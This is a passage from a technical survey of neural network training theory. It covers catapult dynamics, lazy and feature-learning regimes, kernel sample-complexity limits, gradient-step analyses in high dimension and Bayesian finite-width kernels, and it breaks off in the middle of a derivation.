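| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1.98 | 1.99 | −2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 1.93 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | −5.88 | 1.69 | −7.98 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.47 | 0.93 | 15.8 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.16 | −30.4 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 52.2 | 1.80 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.15 | −56.7 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 10.2 | 0.26 |

The loss starts at 0.5 in both networks, then peaks at about 17 in the narrow one and 1,600 in the wide one. Both networks then converge with λ at about 0.15, a thirteenth of its starting value.

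The curvature λ falls because training changes the product ‖p‖‖q‖, where p = u + v and q = u − v. Each step multiplies p by 1 − ηf/√m and q by 1 + ηf/√m, so it multiplies ‖p‖‖q‖ by |1 − η²f²/m|. When f reaches 0, ‖p‖ = ‖q‖ and λ = ‖p‖‖q‖/m. Infinitely small steps would leave the product unchanged, so the network would end with almost the curvature it started with. At m = 100 and η = 1.5, training multiplies ‖p‖‖q‖ by about 0.075 in total. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (2025) proves a related result for shallow linear networks with a nonzero target, where finite steps reduce the imbalance between the layers and infinitely small steps conserve it.

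### Which limit comes first

The width disappears from the update equations if they are written in terms of η²f²/m and ηλ instead of f and λ. *Quadratic models for understanding catapult dynamics of neural networks* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses these variables. With target 0, width affects only the starting value of η²f²/m. This value is closer to zero in a wider network and needs more doublings to reach the same level, so the delay grows only as log m. At a billion units, the peak in the example would come after about 15 steps.

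The infinite-width prediction therefore depends on the order of two limits. If the number of steps is fixed and m goes to infinity, λ stays at 2 and f is exactly 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on. The loss of this limiting model diverges as training continues. If m is fixed and training continues, the loss goes to zero and λ ends near 0.15, however large m is. Lewkowycz and colleagues let the number of steps grow like log m, which preserves the catapult at infinite width. This is consistent with the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, which concerns infinitely small steps.

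The expansions of Huang and Yau and of Dyer and Gur-Ari fail near the peak, where f is of order √m. Every term in the 1/m series is about as large as the others there, so cutting the series off at any order gives a poor approximation.

Zhu and colleagues proved that the effect also occurs in a quadratic approximation to a two-layer ReLU network trained on one example. For η between 2/λ_0 and 4/λ_0, except in a thin margin at each end, the loss rises to at least the order of m(ηλ_0 − 2)²/log m and then falls back to order one. The interval does not narrow as m grows, even though wide networks become linear in their weights within any fixed distance of the start. This is because the weights travel farther in wider networks and leave that region.

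### How far the boundaries carry over

For the linear network with target 0, the upper boundary is known exactly. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, derive the largest learning rate at which gradient descent on u·v converges, for any target and almost any starting point. After rescaling to f = u·v/√m, this rate is 4/λ_0 at every width when the target is 0. They also prove that training with a nonzero target is chaotic at the boundary. Arbitrarily close starting points can lead to solutions with very different weight norms.

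A nonzero target y adds a second limit on the learning rate η. Any solution has f = y and therefore λ ≥ 2|y|/√m, so no solution is stable if η > √m/|y|. At γ = 1/2 and large m, this limit is far above 4/λ_0. But *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (Kalra, He and Barkeshli, 2023) shows that other scalings replace m in these equations with an effective width, which is 1 in the mean-field scaling for any number of units. The kernel can then rise during training, and if the learning rate is above the limit, the kernel ends up oscillating around 2/η. Bordelon and Pehlevan saw the same behaviour in their linear networks.

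Training on one example at a time changes the boundaries again. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gess and Heydecker, 2026) analyses the linear network on inputs of different sizes, all with target 0. Suppose ηλ = 3 and there are two inputs, 1 and √0.5. A step on the larger input doubles |f| and a step on the smaller one halves it. If training draws the larger input 60% of the time, |f| tends to grow and a spike is almost certain. If it draws the larger input 40% of the time, |f| reaches √m only if the larger input happens to come up unusually often, which has a probability of about 26% at 100 units and 7% at 10,000. Gess and Heydecker prove that this probability falls only as a power of the width. Any other way of lowering the curvature substantially is exponentially unlikely.

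Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the three phases on deep networks, including a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 2,048 units on MNIST and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. At learning rates η below 2/λ_0, the top eigenvalue of the NTK stayed constant. Above 2/λ_0, the loss spiked for fewer than ten steps and the eigenvalue fell below 2/η. The lower boundary therefore held, but the upper one did not, since ReLU networks trained at rates up to about 12/λ_0, while tanh networks trained only up to about 4/λ_0.

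They also found that test accuracy was often best at learning rates above 2/λ_0, including in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 512 MNIST images. Giving every run the same number of steps favors large learning rates, because at small ones the parameters barely move from initialization. When the runs instead had the same product of learning rate η and number of steps, and ended with a period at a low rate, the advantage of large rates remained for the Wide ResNet but disappeared for a smaller convolutional network.

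After the spike, training becomes almost linear again. In the two-layer network, a model linearised at step 10 matched the full network's accuracy for learning rates up to about 4/λ_0. At these rates, a catapult replaces the initial kernel with a new one, which then stays nearly fixed.

### An exact solution for small steps

Lewkowycz and colleagues fix the output scale and raise the learning rate. *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (Xu and Ziyin, 2025) instead uses infinitely small training steps and allows any width, output scale and starting weights. Its inputs all lie on one line through the origin, so training is equivalent to training on a single example, whatever the number of samples.

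With output f = c u·v, an input of length 1, target y and the same learning rate for both layers, the equations are

dp/dt = ηc(y − f)p and dq/dt = −ηc(y − f)q,

where p and q are again the sum and difference of the weight vectors. Every component of p grows by the same factor, and every component of q shrinks by that factor. A single number, α = ‖p‖²/‖p_0‖², therefore describes the whole network. If P and Q are the starting values of ‖p‖² and ‖q‖², the output is

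f = (c/4)(αP − Q/α).

Substituting this into dα/dt = 2ηc(y − f)α leaves an equation that is quadratic in α and has a closed-form solution. During training, α moves steadily from 1 to

α_+ = (2/(cP)) (y + √(y² + c²PQ/4)),

and the remaining gap eventually shrinks at the exponential rate 2η√(c²y² + c⁴PQ/4).

The regime depends on which of the two terms under the last square root is larger. The first contains the target, and the second depends only on the starting weights. If the weights start with variance 1, P and Q are both about 2m, and the second term dominates when cm is much larger than |y|. Then α_+ is close to 1, so the weights hardly change. For c = m^(−γ), this puts the boundary at γ = 1, as in the counting argument, but the formula also covers the cases between the two regimes.

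### Alignment, disalignment and rescaling

Xu and Ziyin measure feature learning by the cosine of the angle between u and v. In a lazy network that starts with independent layers, the cosine stays near zero. When the output starts at zero and the layers have equal length, the final cosine is

y/√(y² + c²m²).

With y = 1 and c = 1/√m, the cosine of the angle between the layers is 0.10 at 100 units and 0.01 at 10,000. With c = 1/m it is 0.71 at both widths, so the layers end up 45 degrees apart. Both versions fit the example exactly, but the lazy one (c = 1/√m) does so with nearly perpendicular layers, which need much larger weights than aligned layers would to produce the same output.

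When y > 0, the cosine rises if the output starts below the target and falls if it starts above. Xu and Ziyin call these cases learning by alignment and learning by disalignment, respectively. Suppose c = 1/m, the weights have variance 1 and the starting cosine is 0.9, so the output starts at 0.9. Training the output down to a target of 0.1 lowers the cosine to 0.22 and the product of the layers' lengths to 0.45 times its starting value.

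That change in length is the third mechanism, rescaling. It is the only one possible when the layers start exactly parallel, because the angle between them then cannot change. Xu and Ziyin doubt that rescaling has much to do with learning useful features, since normalising a layer's output does not usually make a network worse. All three mechanisms vanish in the kernel phase, where α_+ tends to 1.

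### The phase diagram and its tests

Xu and Ziyin map the phases by letting the width, output factor, starting variances and learning rates all scale as powers of one parameter. As in the counting argument, the learning rate has to keep the training time of order one; otherwise the network stays frozen or real gradient descent becomes unstable. When this condition holds, the network is in the kernel phase only if the starting-weight term dominates and P/Q tends to 1.

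The condition on P/Q holds for independent layers at infinite width. At finite width, it holds if the starting output is zero, as in the lazy training of Chizat and colleagues, or if one layer's starting weight variance times the other layer's learning rate is far larger than the same product with the layers swapped.

In the diagram, as in Luo and colleagues' work, the Xavier scheme learns features and the He scheme is lazy. The diagram also shows how to move any initialisation into either phase by changing c and η together. For example, the He scheme learns features if c shrinks as 1/m and η grows as m.

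Xu and Ziyin tested the recipe on two-layer ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10. Moving the He scheme into the feature-learning phase raised test accuracy by about 5%, and moving the Xavier scheme into the kernel phase lowered it by about 10%. In the kernel phase, the relative movement of the weights should fall as a power of m, with exponent 0.5 for the NTK scaling, 1 for the modified Xavier scheme and 2 for the He scheme. The measured exponents were 0.47, 1.08 and 1.93. This is good evidence that the phase boundaries also hold for a nonlinear activation and real images.

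The evidence for the mechanisms is more qualitative. In two-layer networks of width 10,000 with ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid and swish activations, the cosine changed in the same direction as in the linear network. A linear network trained on ten-dimensional inputs also showed alignment and disalignment. In a four-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, consecutive layers became more aligned during training, but not when the initial weights were large.

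Xu and Ziyin also trained ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 from different initial scales. Every network fitted the training set perfectly, but larger scales gave lower test accuracy and larger final weights. They attribute this to disalignment, but they report only the size of the weights. A network that starts with larger weights can also end with larger weights for other reasons.

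### Lazy and feature-learning directions in one network

When the data lie on a single line, the network has only one thing to learn, so it must be in one regime or the other. In *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024) study linear networks with many inputs and outputs. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix A, the product of its two weight matrices. A maps each of a set of perpendicular input directions to an output direction, and its singular values are the strengths of these mappings. All weights start with variance σ², and there is no output factor.

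Tu and colleagues find that a singular value s changes at a speed proportional to

2√(s² + σ⁴m²).

This is the kernel of the one-example network, Θ² = Θ_0² + 4c²f², with c = 1, Θ_0 = 2σ²m and f = s. For random Gaussian starting weights and small steps, this description provably holds throughout training with a relative error of at most order √(d/m).

While a singular value s is below σ²m, its direction is lazy and its speed under a given gradient is nearly constant. Above that threshold, the speed grows with s and the direction learns features. For example, if m = 10,000, d = 100 and σ² = 0.001, the threshold is 10 and the singular values start at around 1, so every direction begins lazy. Under the same gradient, a direction that reaches s = 100 moves ten times as fast as one still near zero.

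In the mixed case, the lazy start is useful because it turns each direction towards the target before the fast growth begins. If both layers instead start small and exactly balanced, about half of the directions randomly begin with the wrong sign and get stuck at zero.

Tu and colleagues apply this to recovering a d × d matrix of low rank from a noisy copy. The true singular values are of order d, and those of the noise are at most about √d. If σ²m is much larger than d, every direction learns at the same speed, so the network fits the noise along with the signal and the test error never approaches zero. If σ²m is much smaller than d, the true directions cross the threshold and finish learning while the noise directions have barely moved. Stopping then gives a test error that goes to zero as d grows. In simulations with a matrix of rank 5, the singular values under gradient descent closely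 matched the predictions. Going further into the feature-learning regime lowered the error but required more training steps.

Whether the network is lazy therefore depends on the task as well as the scale. If its starting output does not grow with d, the network needs more than about d² units to be lazy on this problem, which is 10,000 for d = 100. If the true matrix had full rank and singular values of order √d, about d units would be enough.

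*From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives exact solutions, including the finite-width NTK, for networks with several data directions and a special family of starting weights. In these solutions, the transition from lazy to rich training depends on both the overall scale of the two layers and their relative scale. *Get rich quick* (2024) solves a minimal model with unbalanced layers and finds separate phases of alignment and fitting.

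### What a linear activation leaves out

The exact solutions of these models show that finite networks can leave the kernel regime through large steps or small output scales, and exactly where this happens. They show much less about the benefits of feature learning. A linear network can represent only linear functions, so feature learning cannot give it a feature like x². In Xu and Ziyin's model, networks with different scalings and initialisations reach the same final error on the data line and differ only in their weights and the path of training. The accuracy gains they report come from ReLU networks, which the solution does not cover. In the matrix problem of Tu and colleagues, feature learning improves predictions, but only because the target has low rank and training stops early.

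A nonlinear activation can also let a network learn in ways that a linear network cannot. Lewkowycz and colleagues suspect that ReLU has its own mechanism for reducing curvature, which would explain why its learning-rate limit of 12/λ_0 is three times the linear one. Gess and Heydecker extend their theorem to ReLU, but only for one-dimensional inputs and an asymmetric initialisation that splits the network into two independent linear ones.

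Data with more directions pose a separate obstacle. Xu and Ziyin's solution relies on quantities that training conserves, such as the product of each p_i and q_i. They point out that training more general networks may conserve far fewer quantities than there are weights, so these networks may have no exact solution.

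## Gradient descent when width, samples and input dimension grow together

When the input dimension d is large, the training of a two-layer network with a nonlinear activation becomes predictable even without an exact solution, because sums over many input components fluctuate very little. Theorists use this limit to calculate how many samples a kernel method and a trained network need to learn the same target.

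### What a fixed kernel can fit

The NNGP kernel and the NTK depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, so rotating all the data leaves them unchanged. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) prove a limit for all such kernels when the inputs lie at random on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. If the number of samples n is well above d^k and well below d^(k+1) for some whole number k, a kernel method can fit at most the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree k in the input components, and the rest stays in the error. Kernel ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients, reaches this limit even when the penalty is close to zero.

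The powers of d come from counting coefficients. A general quadratic function of 100 inputs has about 5,000 products x_i x_j, each with its own coefficient. A kernel that treats all directions alike gives these products equal weight, so the data have to determine every coefficient.

The proof treats the kernel predictor f(x) = Σ c_j h(x·x_j/d) as a two-layer network with n hidden units, activation h, and the training inputs as hidden weights. Because the inputs are random, this network has frozen random features, and the theorem follows from a bound on what n such features can express.

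One example of a target that depends on a single direction of the input is y = max(z, 0) − 0.399, where z = β·x and β is an unknown unit vector. Apart from the constant, a single ReLU unit represents it exactly. In high dimension z is almost a standard Gaussian variable, and the target has mean 0 and variance 0.341. Its polynomial parts are easiest to find with the Hermite polynomials H_1 = z, H_2 = z² − 1, H_3 = z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. The linear part accounts for 73% of the variance, the quadratic part 23%, the cubic part none and the quartic part 2%. The table shows the share of the variance that the best kernel method misses at d = 100, for this target and for y = H_3(z).

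| Samples | Highest degree fitted | Error, ReLU target | Error, H_3 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | 1 | 27% | 100% |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 2 | 3.3% | 100% |
| 1 million to 100 million | 3 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 100 million to 10 billion | 4 | 1.4% | 0% |

The theorem describes large d, so at d = 100 the error would change gradually near the edges of each range. Still, a kernel method needs about a million samples to make any progress on the cubic target, even though the only unknown in either target is a direction with 100 components. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an earlier proof that gradient descent on a single unit learns a target of the form σ(β·x) efficiently, so the difficulty comes from the kernel.

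Depth does not help, because the NTK of a fully connected network with any number of layers has the same rotational symmetry. Width sets a similar limit, even with unlimited data. A network of m frozen random units fits the target only up to degree k when m is between d^k and d^(k+1). Linearising the network in its hidden weights gives d times as many parameters and raises the degree to k + 1. A lazy network with d = 1,000 and m = 30,000 therefore cannot fit a target like H_3, however many samples it has.

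Ghorbani and colleagues checked this at d = 30 and d = 50. When the target was the sum of x_i³ − 3x_i over the input coordinates, the linearised network did no better than a constant prediction. A network whose hidden weights pointed along individual input axes did much better, but they picked those axes using the known target, so the comparison doesn't show whether training would find them. The limit also depends on inputs that vary equally in all directions. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that if real inputs lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace, the dimension of that subspace may replace d.

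### One gradient step in the proportional regime

In the proportional regime, the width m, the number of samples n and the input dimension d go to infinity together at fixed ratios. The width is then comparable to the number of samples, far below the n³ or more that Huang and Yau's theorems require for a frozen or nearly frozen NTK. Since n grows in proportion to d, fixed kernels can fit only the linear part of the target. This holds for the random initial features, the NTK features of the finite network and rotationally symmetric kernels in general.

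Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, asked whether a single step of gradient descent can break this barrier. Their inputs have independent standard Gaussian components. Each entry of the hidden weight vectors w_i starts with variance 1/d, so each w_i has length about 1 and w_i·x is of order one. The output scale is equivalent to mean-field scaling with output weights a_i of variance 1. They hold the output weights at their starting values and take one step on the hidden weights, using all n examples. They then fit the output weights by ridge regression on n new examples, because the proofs need the features to be independent of the data in the second fit.

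The step changes the weight matrix in a very simple way.

1. The starting output is only about 1/√m, so the errors are almost equal to the targets. With learning rate r, the hidden weights of unit i change by (r/m) a_i × (1/n) Σ y_j σ′(w_i·x_j) x_j, where the sum runs over the examples.
2. The slope σ′(w_i·x_j) has an average μ and a remainder that varies from unit to unit. The average changes w_i by (rμ/m) a_i b, where b = (1/n) Σ y_j x_j is the same vector for every unit.
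3. The remainder also moves each unit by about r/m, but in a nearly unrelated direction for each one. The moves along b add up across units, so they give the change in the weight matrix a largest singular value of about √m × r/m = r/√m. The unrelated moves contribute only about r/m.

The change is a rank-one matrix, with every row a multiple of b, apart from a relative error of about 1/√m. Ba and colleagues prove this with an error bound of log²n/√n, up to a constant.

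The vector b is a linear estimate of the target's direction. For the ReLU target, its component along β tends to the average of yz, which is 0.5, and sampling noise adds a perpendicular component with squared length 0.341 d/n. The cosine of the angle between b and β is therefore 0.65 at n = d and 0.86 at n = 4d.

The benefit of this alignment depends on the learning rate r. Ba and colleagues compare r = √m with r = m, the rate the counting argument gives for γ = 1. In a network of 10,000 units, the small step changes each unit's weights by about 1% of their length, and the large step by an amount comparable to their length.

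Let t = b·x and s_i = rμa_i/m. After the step, unit i computes

σ(w_i·x + s_i t) = σ(w_i·x) + s_i t σ′(w_i·x) + ½ s_i² t² σ″(w_i·x) + …

The term with t^k adds a pattern of length about √m (r/m)^k across the units. The pattern stands out from the random features only if this length does not shrink as m grows. At r = √m, the length is about 1 for k = 1 and 1/√m for k = 2, so the network gains only the feature t, which is linear in x. At r = m, the length is about √m for every k, and the output layer can represent nonlinear functions of t.

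Ba and colleagues prove that, after the small step, the trained features give the same test error as a linear model with added noise, provided the activation is an odd function. These features improve on the random ones but cannot beat the best linear predictor. After the large step, the network can beat that predictor, and therefore the fixed kernels, for some targets. In simulations with erf units, too, only the large step took the error below that of the best linear predictor.

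For rates between these two, r = m^(1/2+θ) with 0 < θ < 1/2, the pattern for t^k has length m^(1/2 − k(1/2 − θ)). This length stops shrinking as m grows once θ reaches (k − 1)/(2k), which is 1/4 for the quadratic term and 1/3 for the cubic one. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) reports that an earlier analysis found jumps in the training and test errors at exactly these values.

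At a fixed width and output scale, the size of one gradient step determines whether the network escapes the kernel limit. Ba and colleagues expect that roughly orthogonal inputs could replace the Gaussian ones, and *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to mixtures of Gaussians.

### The information exponent

The rank-one step works only if b points towards the target's direction, which requires the average of yz to be nonzero. The information exponent generalises this condition. It is the lowest degree among the non-constant Hermite polynomials that appear in the target as a function of z. The ReLU target has exponent 1, z² has exponent 2, and H_3 has exponent 3. The cube z³ equals H_3 + 3H_1, so its exponent is 1.

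Moniri and Hassani review earlier results showing that one gradient step needs about d^k samples to find the direction of a target with exponent k. For H_3 that is about d^3, so one step is no better than a kernel. One step does better on targets such as the ReLU unit, whose linear part lets it find the direction from about d samples. After a large step, the network can fit the higher-degree parts as functions of a single variable, whereas a kernel has to learn them coefficient by coefficient.

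If the target is a sum of functions of several directions, one gradient step also cannot separate those directions, because the update is rank-one and b is a single mixture of them.

### What a second step adds

Moniri and Hassani analyze two gradient steps on the hidden weights in the proportional regime, with learning rates m^(1/2+θ_1) and m^(1/2+θ_2) in the notation above, where θ_1 and θ_2 are both below 1/2. Their loss depends only on the correlation between outputs and targets, so the gradient does not depend on the size of the current output. The same is nearly true at initialization for Ba and colleagues' network, because its output starts close to zero.

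The second gradient differs from the first because the slopes have changed. Unit i now has slope σ′(w_i·x_j + s_i t_j) at example j, where w_i is its starting weight vector and t_j = b·x_j. Expanding in powers of s_i gives a series of new directions,

v_k = (1/n) Σ y_j t_j^k x_j,

and unit i moves along v_k in proportion to a_i s_i^k. The same count as before gives this part of the change a largest singular value of about m^(θ_2 − k(1/2 − θ_1)). It survives at large m if k is at most θ_2/(1/2 − θ_1), so the second step adds as many directions as there are whole numbers k from 1 up to this ratio. With θ_1 = 0.3 and θ_2 = 0.4 there are two, and with both exponents at 0.4 there are four. If the exponents add up to less than 1/2 there are none, and on the same data the two steps amount to one step with the sum of the two learning rates.

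Whether these directions are useful depends on which data the second step uses. Suppose the target has no linear part. On fresh examples, t_j is then just noise, unrelated to y_j and to z_j, and the component of v_k along β averages to zero for every k. On reused examples, b already contains the contribution y_j x_j/n from example j. Since x_j·x_j is about d, this gives

t_j ≈ (d/n) y_j + noise.

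The powers of t_j now contain powers of the label, so the second gradient can depend on the averages of quantities such as zy³, which may be nonzero even when the average of zy is zero. For y = H_3(z), the average of zy³ is 324, and the component of v_2 along β tends to 324(d/n)². This component shrinks as n/d grows because each example has less influence on b.

Moniri and Hassani tested this on the H_3 target with tanh units, n = 40,000, d = 14,000 and m = 20,000. With θ_1 = 0.3 and θ_2 = 0.4, the second step on reused data added a direction to the weight matrix that aligned with β, but on fresh data no direction aligned with β. The formula allows two new directions, but only one appeared because tanh is odd and the k = 1 term vanishes. A kernel method would need about d³ samples for this target, or 2.7 trillion.

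A separate simulation with 6,000 samples and d between 600 and 12,000, averaged over 100 trials, matched the predicted component along β. The theorems cover polynomial activations and targets and describe the weights, not the test error. Moniri and Hassani rely on earlier results for the claim that refitting the output layer after alignment gives good predictions.

Reuse cannot help with an even target such as y = z². Inputs with z and −z have the same label, so z times any function of y averages to zero, and the argument fails for every power k.

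### How many samples an even target needs

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study networks of fixed width as the number of samples n and the input dimension d grow together. They use mean-field scaling and train only the hidden weights, with full-batch gradient descent on Gaussian inputs. The targets depend on a few directions of the input, which they classify as easy or hard.

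A direction is hard if the component of z along it has mean zero conditional on the label and the other relevant components. The direction of H_3 is therefore easy, and the direction of z² is hard. A target can have both kinds of direction. For example, if y is a generic symmetric function of z_1 and z_2, the direction z_1 + z_2 is easy and z_1 − z_2 is hard.

Montanari and Wang prove that after any fixed number of steps, the weights remain uncorrelated with the hard directions as d grows. The weights still move to fit accidental patterns in the finite sample, so the features change in a way that depends on the data, but this produces no useful learning. In this regime, large weight movement alone is not evidence that a network has learned the structure in its data.

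Escape takes longer and depends on the curvature of the loss. For a single unit, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss is

(1/n) Σ g_j x_j x_j^T,

where the number g_j depends on the label of example j and the unit's current output. When y = z² and the output is too low, examples with large labels have negative g_j. These are the examples with large z², so the loss curves downwards most strongly along β. With few samples, random variation in the other directions hides this. Once n/d passes a threshold, one negative eigenvalue separates from the rest, and its eigenvector has a lasting overlap with β.

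A random starting vector has only about 1/√d overlap with β. Each step multiplies the component along the negative eigenvector by a constant factor above 1, so the overlap becomes visible after a number of steps proportional to log d.

For y = z², the predicted threshold is n/d ≈ 6.0 for a unit with the GeLU activation, a smooth version of ReLU, and about 3.6 for one with the activation 9(1 − e^(−z²/9)), which is close to z² for small z. Montanari and Wang trained single units at d = 1,000 to 4,000, with 60 runs at each setting and up to 1,000 steps. The share of runs that found the direction jumped from near zero to near one around the predicted values. At d = 1,000, the GeLU unit needs about 6,000 samples, while a kernel method needs on the order of a million.

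The network is still far from optimal, since the best known efficient algorithm starts to find the direction at n/d = 1/2. Gradient descent acts here like an algorithm that estimates the direction from a weighted average of the x_j x_j^T. The weights g_j depend on the activation, the loss and the training so far, and are not tuned for the task. They get worse early in training. For GeLU, the threshold computed at initialization is 4.35, and it rises to about 6 as the unit fits noise. Starting from a good spectral estimate of β instead of random weights reduced the required n/d about fivefold.

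The delay before escape produces grokking, in which a network's test error falls long after its training error. In runs with d = 5,000 and a GeLU unit, the unit did not find the direction at n/d = 5. It found the direction after about 300 steps at n/d = 10 and after about 100 steps at n/d = 15. At n/d = 50, the delay was hardly visible. The delay lengthens near the threshold because the negative eigenvalue is then barely separated from the other eigenvalues.

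Montanari and Wang fully prove the threshold for the curvature along the training path. They extend it to the behaviour of gradient descent over log d steps with a heuristic argument, which their simulations support. For wide networks, the smallest eigenvalue of the curvature matrix matches the smallest one found by treating each unit separately, up to an error of order 1/m, and the threshold is that of the unit that escapes most easily. The theorems require a loss with bounded slope, unless the targets and the activation are bounded. The simulations use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

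### Learning first and overfitting later

The single unit fits noise, which raises the question of when a wide network starts to overfit. Mei and colleagues' bounds cover training on fresh examples and leave this question open. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) train both layers together with very small steps, reusing a fixed dataset.

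The number of samples per hidden weight, ρ = n/(md), stays fixed as the network widens. The inputs are Gaussian, and the label is a function of the input's projection onto one direction, plus noise with standard deviation τ. The function has a nonzero linear part, so its information exponent is 1. Each hidden weight vector keeps length 1, and the time unit corresponds to a learning rate proportional to m, as in mean-field training.

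When all output weights start at the same size a_0, independent of m, training goes through three stages.

1. At times of order 1, the hidden weights turn towards the target's direction. Training and test error fall together and stay almost equal.
2. At times between 1 and m, the output weights slowly grow. The training error falls slowly, and the test error stays roughly constant.
3. At times of order m and later, the output weights reach a size of order √m, the training error goes to zero, and the test error rises.

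In the third stage, the hidden weights also turn away from the target's direction, and their component along it falls to about 1/√m. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. The test error ends at the level of a kernel method whose kernel does not depend on the data, even if the network started outside the kernel regime and learned the right feature along the way.

The size of the output weights controls when the network can fit noise. A 1996 theorem of Bartlett's limits how well a network's outputs can match random noise on n examples. The limit is proportional to the average size of the output weights times √(d/n), where √(d/n) = 1/√(ρm). For an activation with slope at most 1, the average size must therefore reach at least about τ√(ρm) to fit noise of standard deviation τ. This is about 16 when m = 10,000, ρ = 0.3 and τ = 0.3. After the early learning, the output weights grow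 at a rate of only about 1/m, so reaching this size takes a time of order m or more.

Wider networks therefore overfit later, provided the number of samples grows in proportion to the width. This contradicts the intuition that more parameters make overfitting easier. The best time to stop training is at the end of the first stage, and continuing until the training error is zero is usually a mistake on noisy data.

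If the output weights start at a size of order √m, the network has the γ = 1/2 scaling, and the useful stage largely disappears. Within a time of order 1/m, each hidden weight vector moves by about 1/√m, and the network reaches roughly the error of the best linear predictor, as NTK theory suggests. At times of order 1, the hidden weights move by an amount of order one, even though this scaling produces lazy training when n is fixed. They move this far because the number of samples is now proportional to the number of weights, and fitting that many samples requires substantial movement. The movement is at right angles to the target's direction, so the training error falls while the test error does not. If the initial output weights are large enough, the network fits all the noise at this stage. Otherwise the output weights first have to grow, which again takes a time of order m.

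These results come from dynamical mean-field theory, a technique from statistical physics that replaces the training process with a few equations for averages. Montanari and Urbani simplify further by replacing each example's error, as a function of the weights, with a random Gaussian function that has the same mean and covariance. They compare the theory with ordinary two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent at d = 200. The predicted curves for output weights and errors agree well with the measured ones, both when the labels are pure noise and when they depend on a hidden direction.

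Two results about early training have been proved without the Gaussian approximation. If the output weights start at order 1, the gap between test and training error at time t is at most a constant times (a_0 + a_1 t)²/√m, where a_1 does not depend on m. The gap is therefore negligible until t is around m^(1/4), which is 10 for a network of 10,000 units, whereas the approximate theory predicts overfitting at times of order 10,000. The second result is that the network follows the mean-field equations up to a time proportional to the cube root of log m. The account of the late stages, including the unlearning, relies on the approximate theory and the simulations.

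Montanari and Urbani's networks learn before they overfit, while Montanari and Wang's single units overfit first, because the settings differ in two ways. The wide networks have n/d = ρm, so the samples per input dimension grow with the width and overfitting is slow, while a single unit at n/d = 10 can fit some noise within a few steps. The wide networks' target also has a linear part, which gives it an easy direction that gradient descent finds in a time of order 1, whereas the single units' target, z², has a hard direction that takes a number of steps growing with log d. Montanari and Urbani leave the full analysis of targets with several directions to future work because it would require training times that also grow with log d.

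## Bayesian theories of trained networks at finite width

Analyzing gradient descent requires tracking the weights through every step of training. Adding random noise and weight decay to the training avoids this, because the distribution of the weights eventually stops depending on their starting values and has a simple formula.

### Training as sampling

Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Suppose each small step of gradient descent also gives every weight a random Gaussian kick. The weights then never stop moving, but their probability distribution settles down. For the two-layer network f(x) = Σ a_i erf(w_i·x), it settles at

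p(a, w) ∝ exp[ −Σ (y_j − f(x_j))²/(2τ²) − m Σ a_i²/(2s_a²) − d Σ ‖w_i‖²/(2s_w²) ].

The strength of the kicks sets τ, and the weight decay on each layer sets s_a and s_w. Without training data, each output weight would have variance s_a²/m and each hidden weight variance s_w²/d.

Bayesian statistics gives the same formula. If the weights have these variances before we see any data, and the labels have Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ, then p is the posterior, the distribution of the weights given the data. Each trained network is one sample from the posterior, and the theory predicts averages over samples, such as the average output f̄.

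At infinite width, f̄ is the kernel ridge regression predictor with the NNGP kernel and a penalty whose strength is set by τ². The NTK does not appear because the noise removes the dependence on the initial weights, whereas in lazy training the weights stay close to their initial values.

The distribution can take a very long time to settle. In one experiment in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning*, Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2021) trained small networks for seven million passes through the data.

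### The data-aware kernel

At finite width the hidden features adapt to the data, so the NNGP kernel is no longer exact. Seroussi and colleagues derive a data-aware kernel to replace it, for networks of any depth. Kothapalli and Tirer write out this kernel for two-layer erf networks and use it to predict NC1, a measure of neural collapse. The derivation has five steps.

1. For fixed hidden weights, the output is linear in the output weights, so the average over the output weights is exact. The outputs on the training inputs are then Gaussian under the prior, and their covariance matrix has entries (s_a²/m) Σ erf(w_i·x_j) erf(w_i·x_k), with the sum running over the units.
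2. Each unit supplies only 1/m of this matrix. In a wide layer, any one unit therefore sees the others only through the average matrix Q. Its own log-probability is, up to a constant,

   −d‖w‖²/(2s_w²) + (s_a²/2m) [ (Σ r_j erf(w·x_j))² − Σ B_jk erf(w·x_j) erf(w·x_k) ],

   where r_j = (y_j − f̄(x_j))/τ² is the rescaled error on example j and B is the inverse of Q + τ²I. The first sum in the bracket makes a unit more probable if its activations match the errors that remain. The second sum is usually a smaller correction in the opposite direction.
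3. This distribution is not Gaussian, because erf is curved. Seroussi and colleagues replace it with the closest Gaussian, which has mean zero because erf is odd. Its covariance C, a d × d matrix, satisfies

   C⁻¹ = (d/s_w²) I − (1/m) Σ (r_j r_k − B_jk) ∂Q_jk/∂C.

4. The covariance C determines the kernel. Q_jk is s_a² times the erf formula for the NNGP kernel, with K_jk = x_j·Cx_k in place of x_j·x_k.

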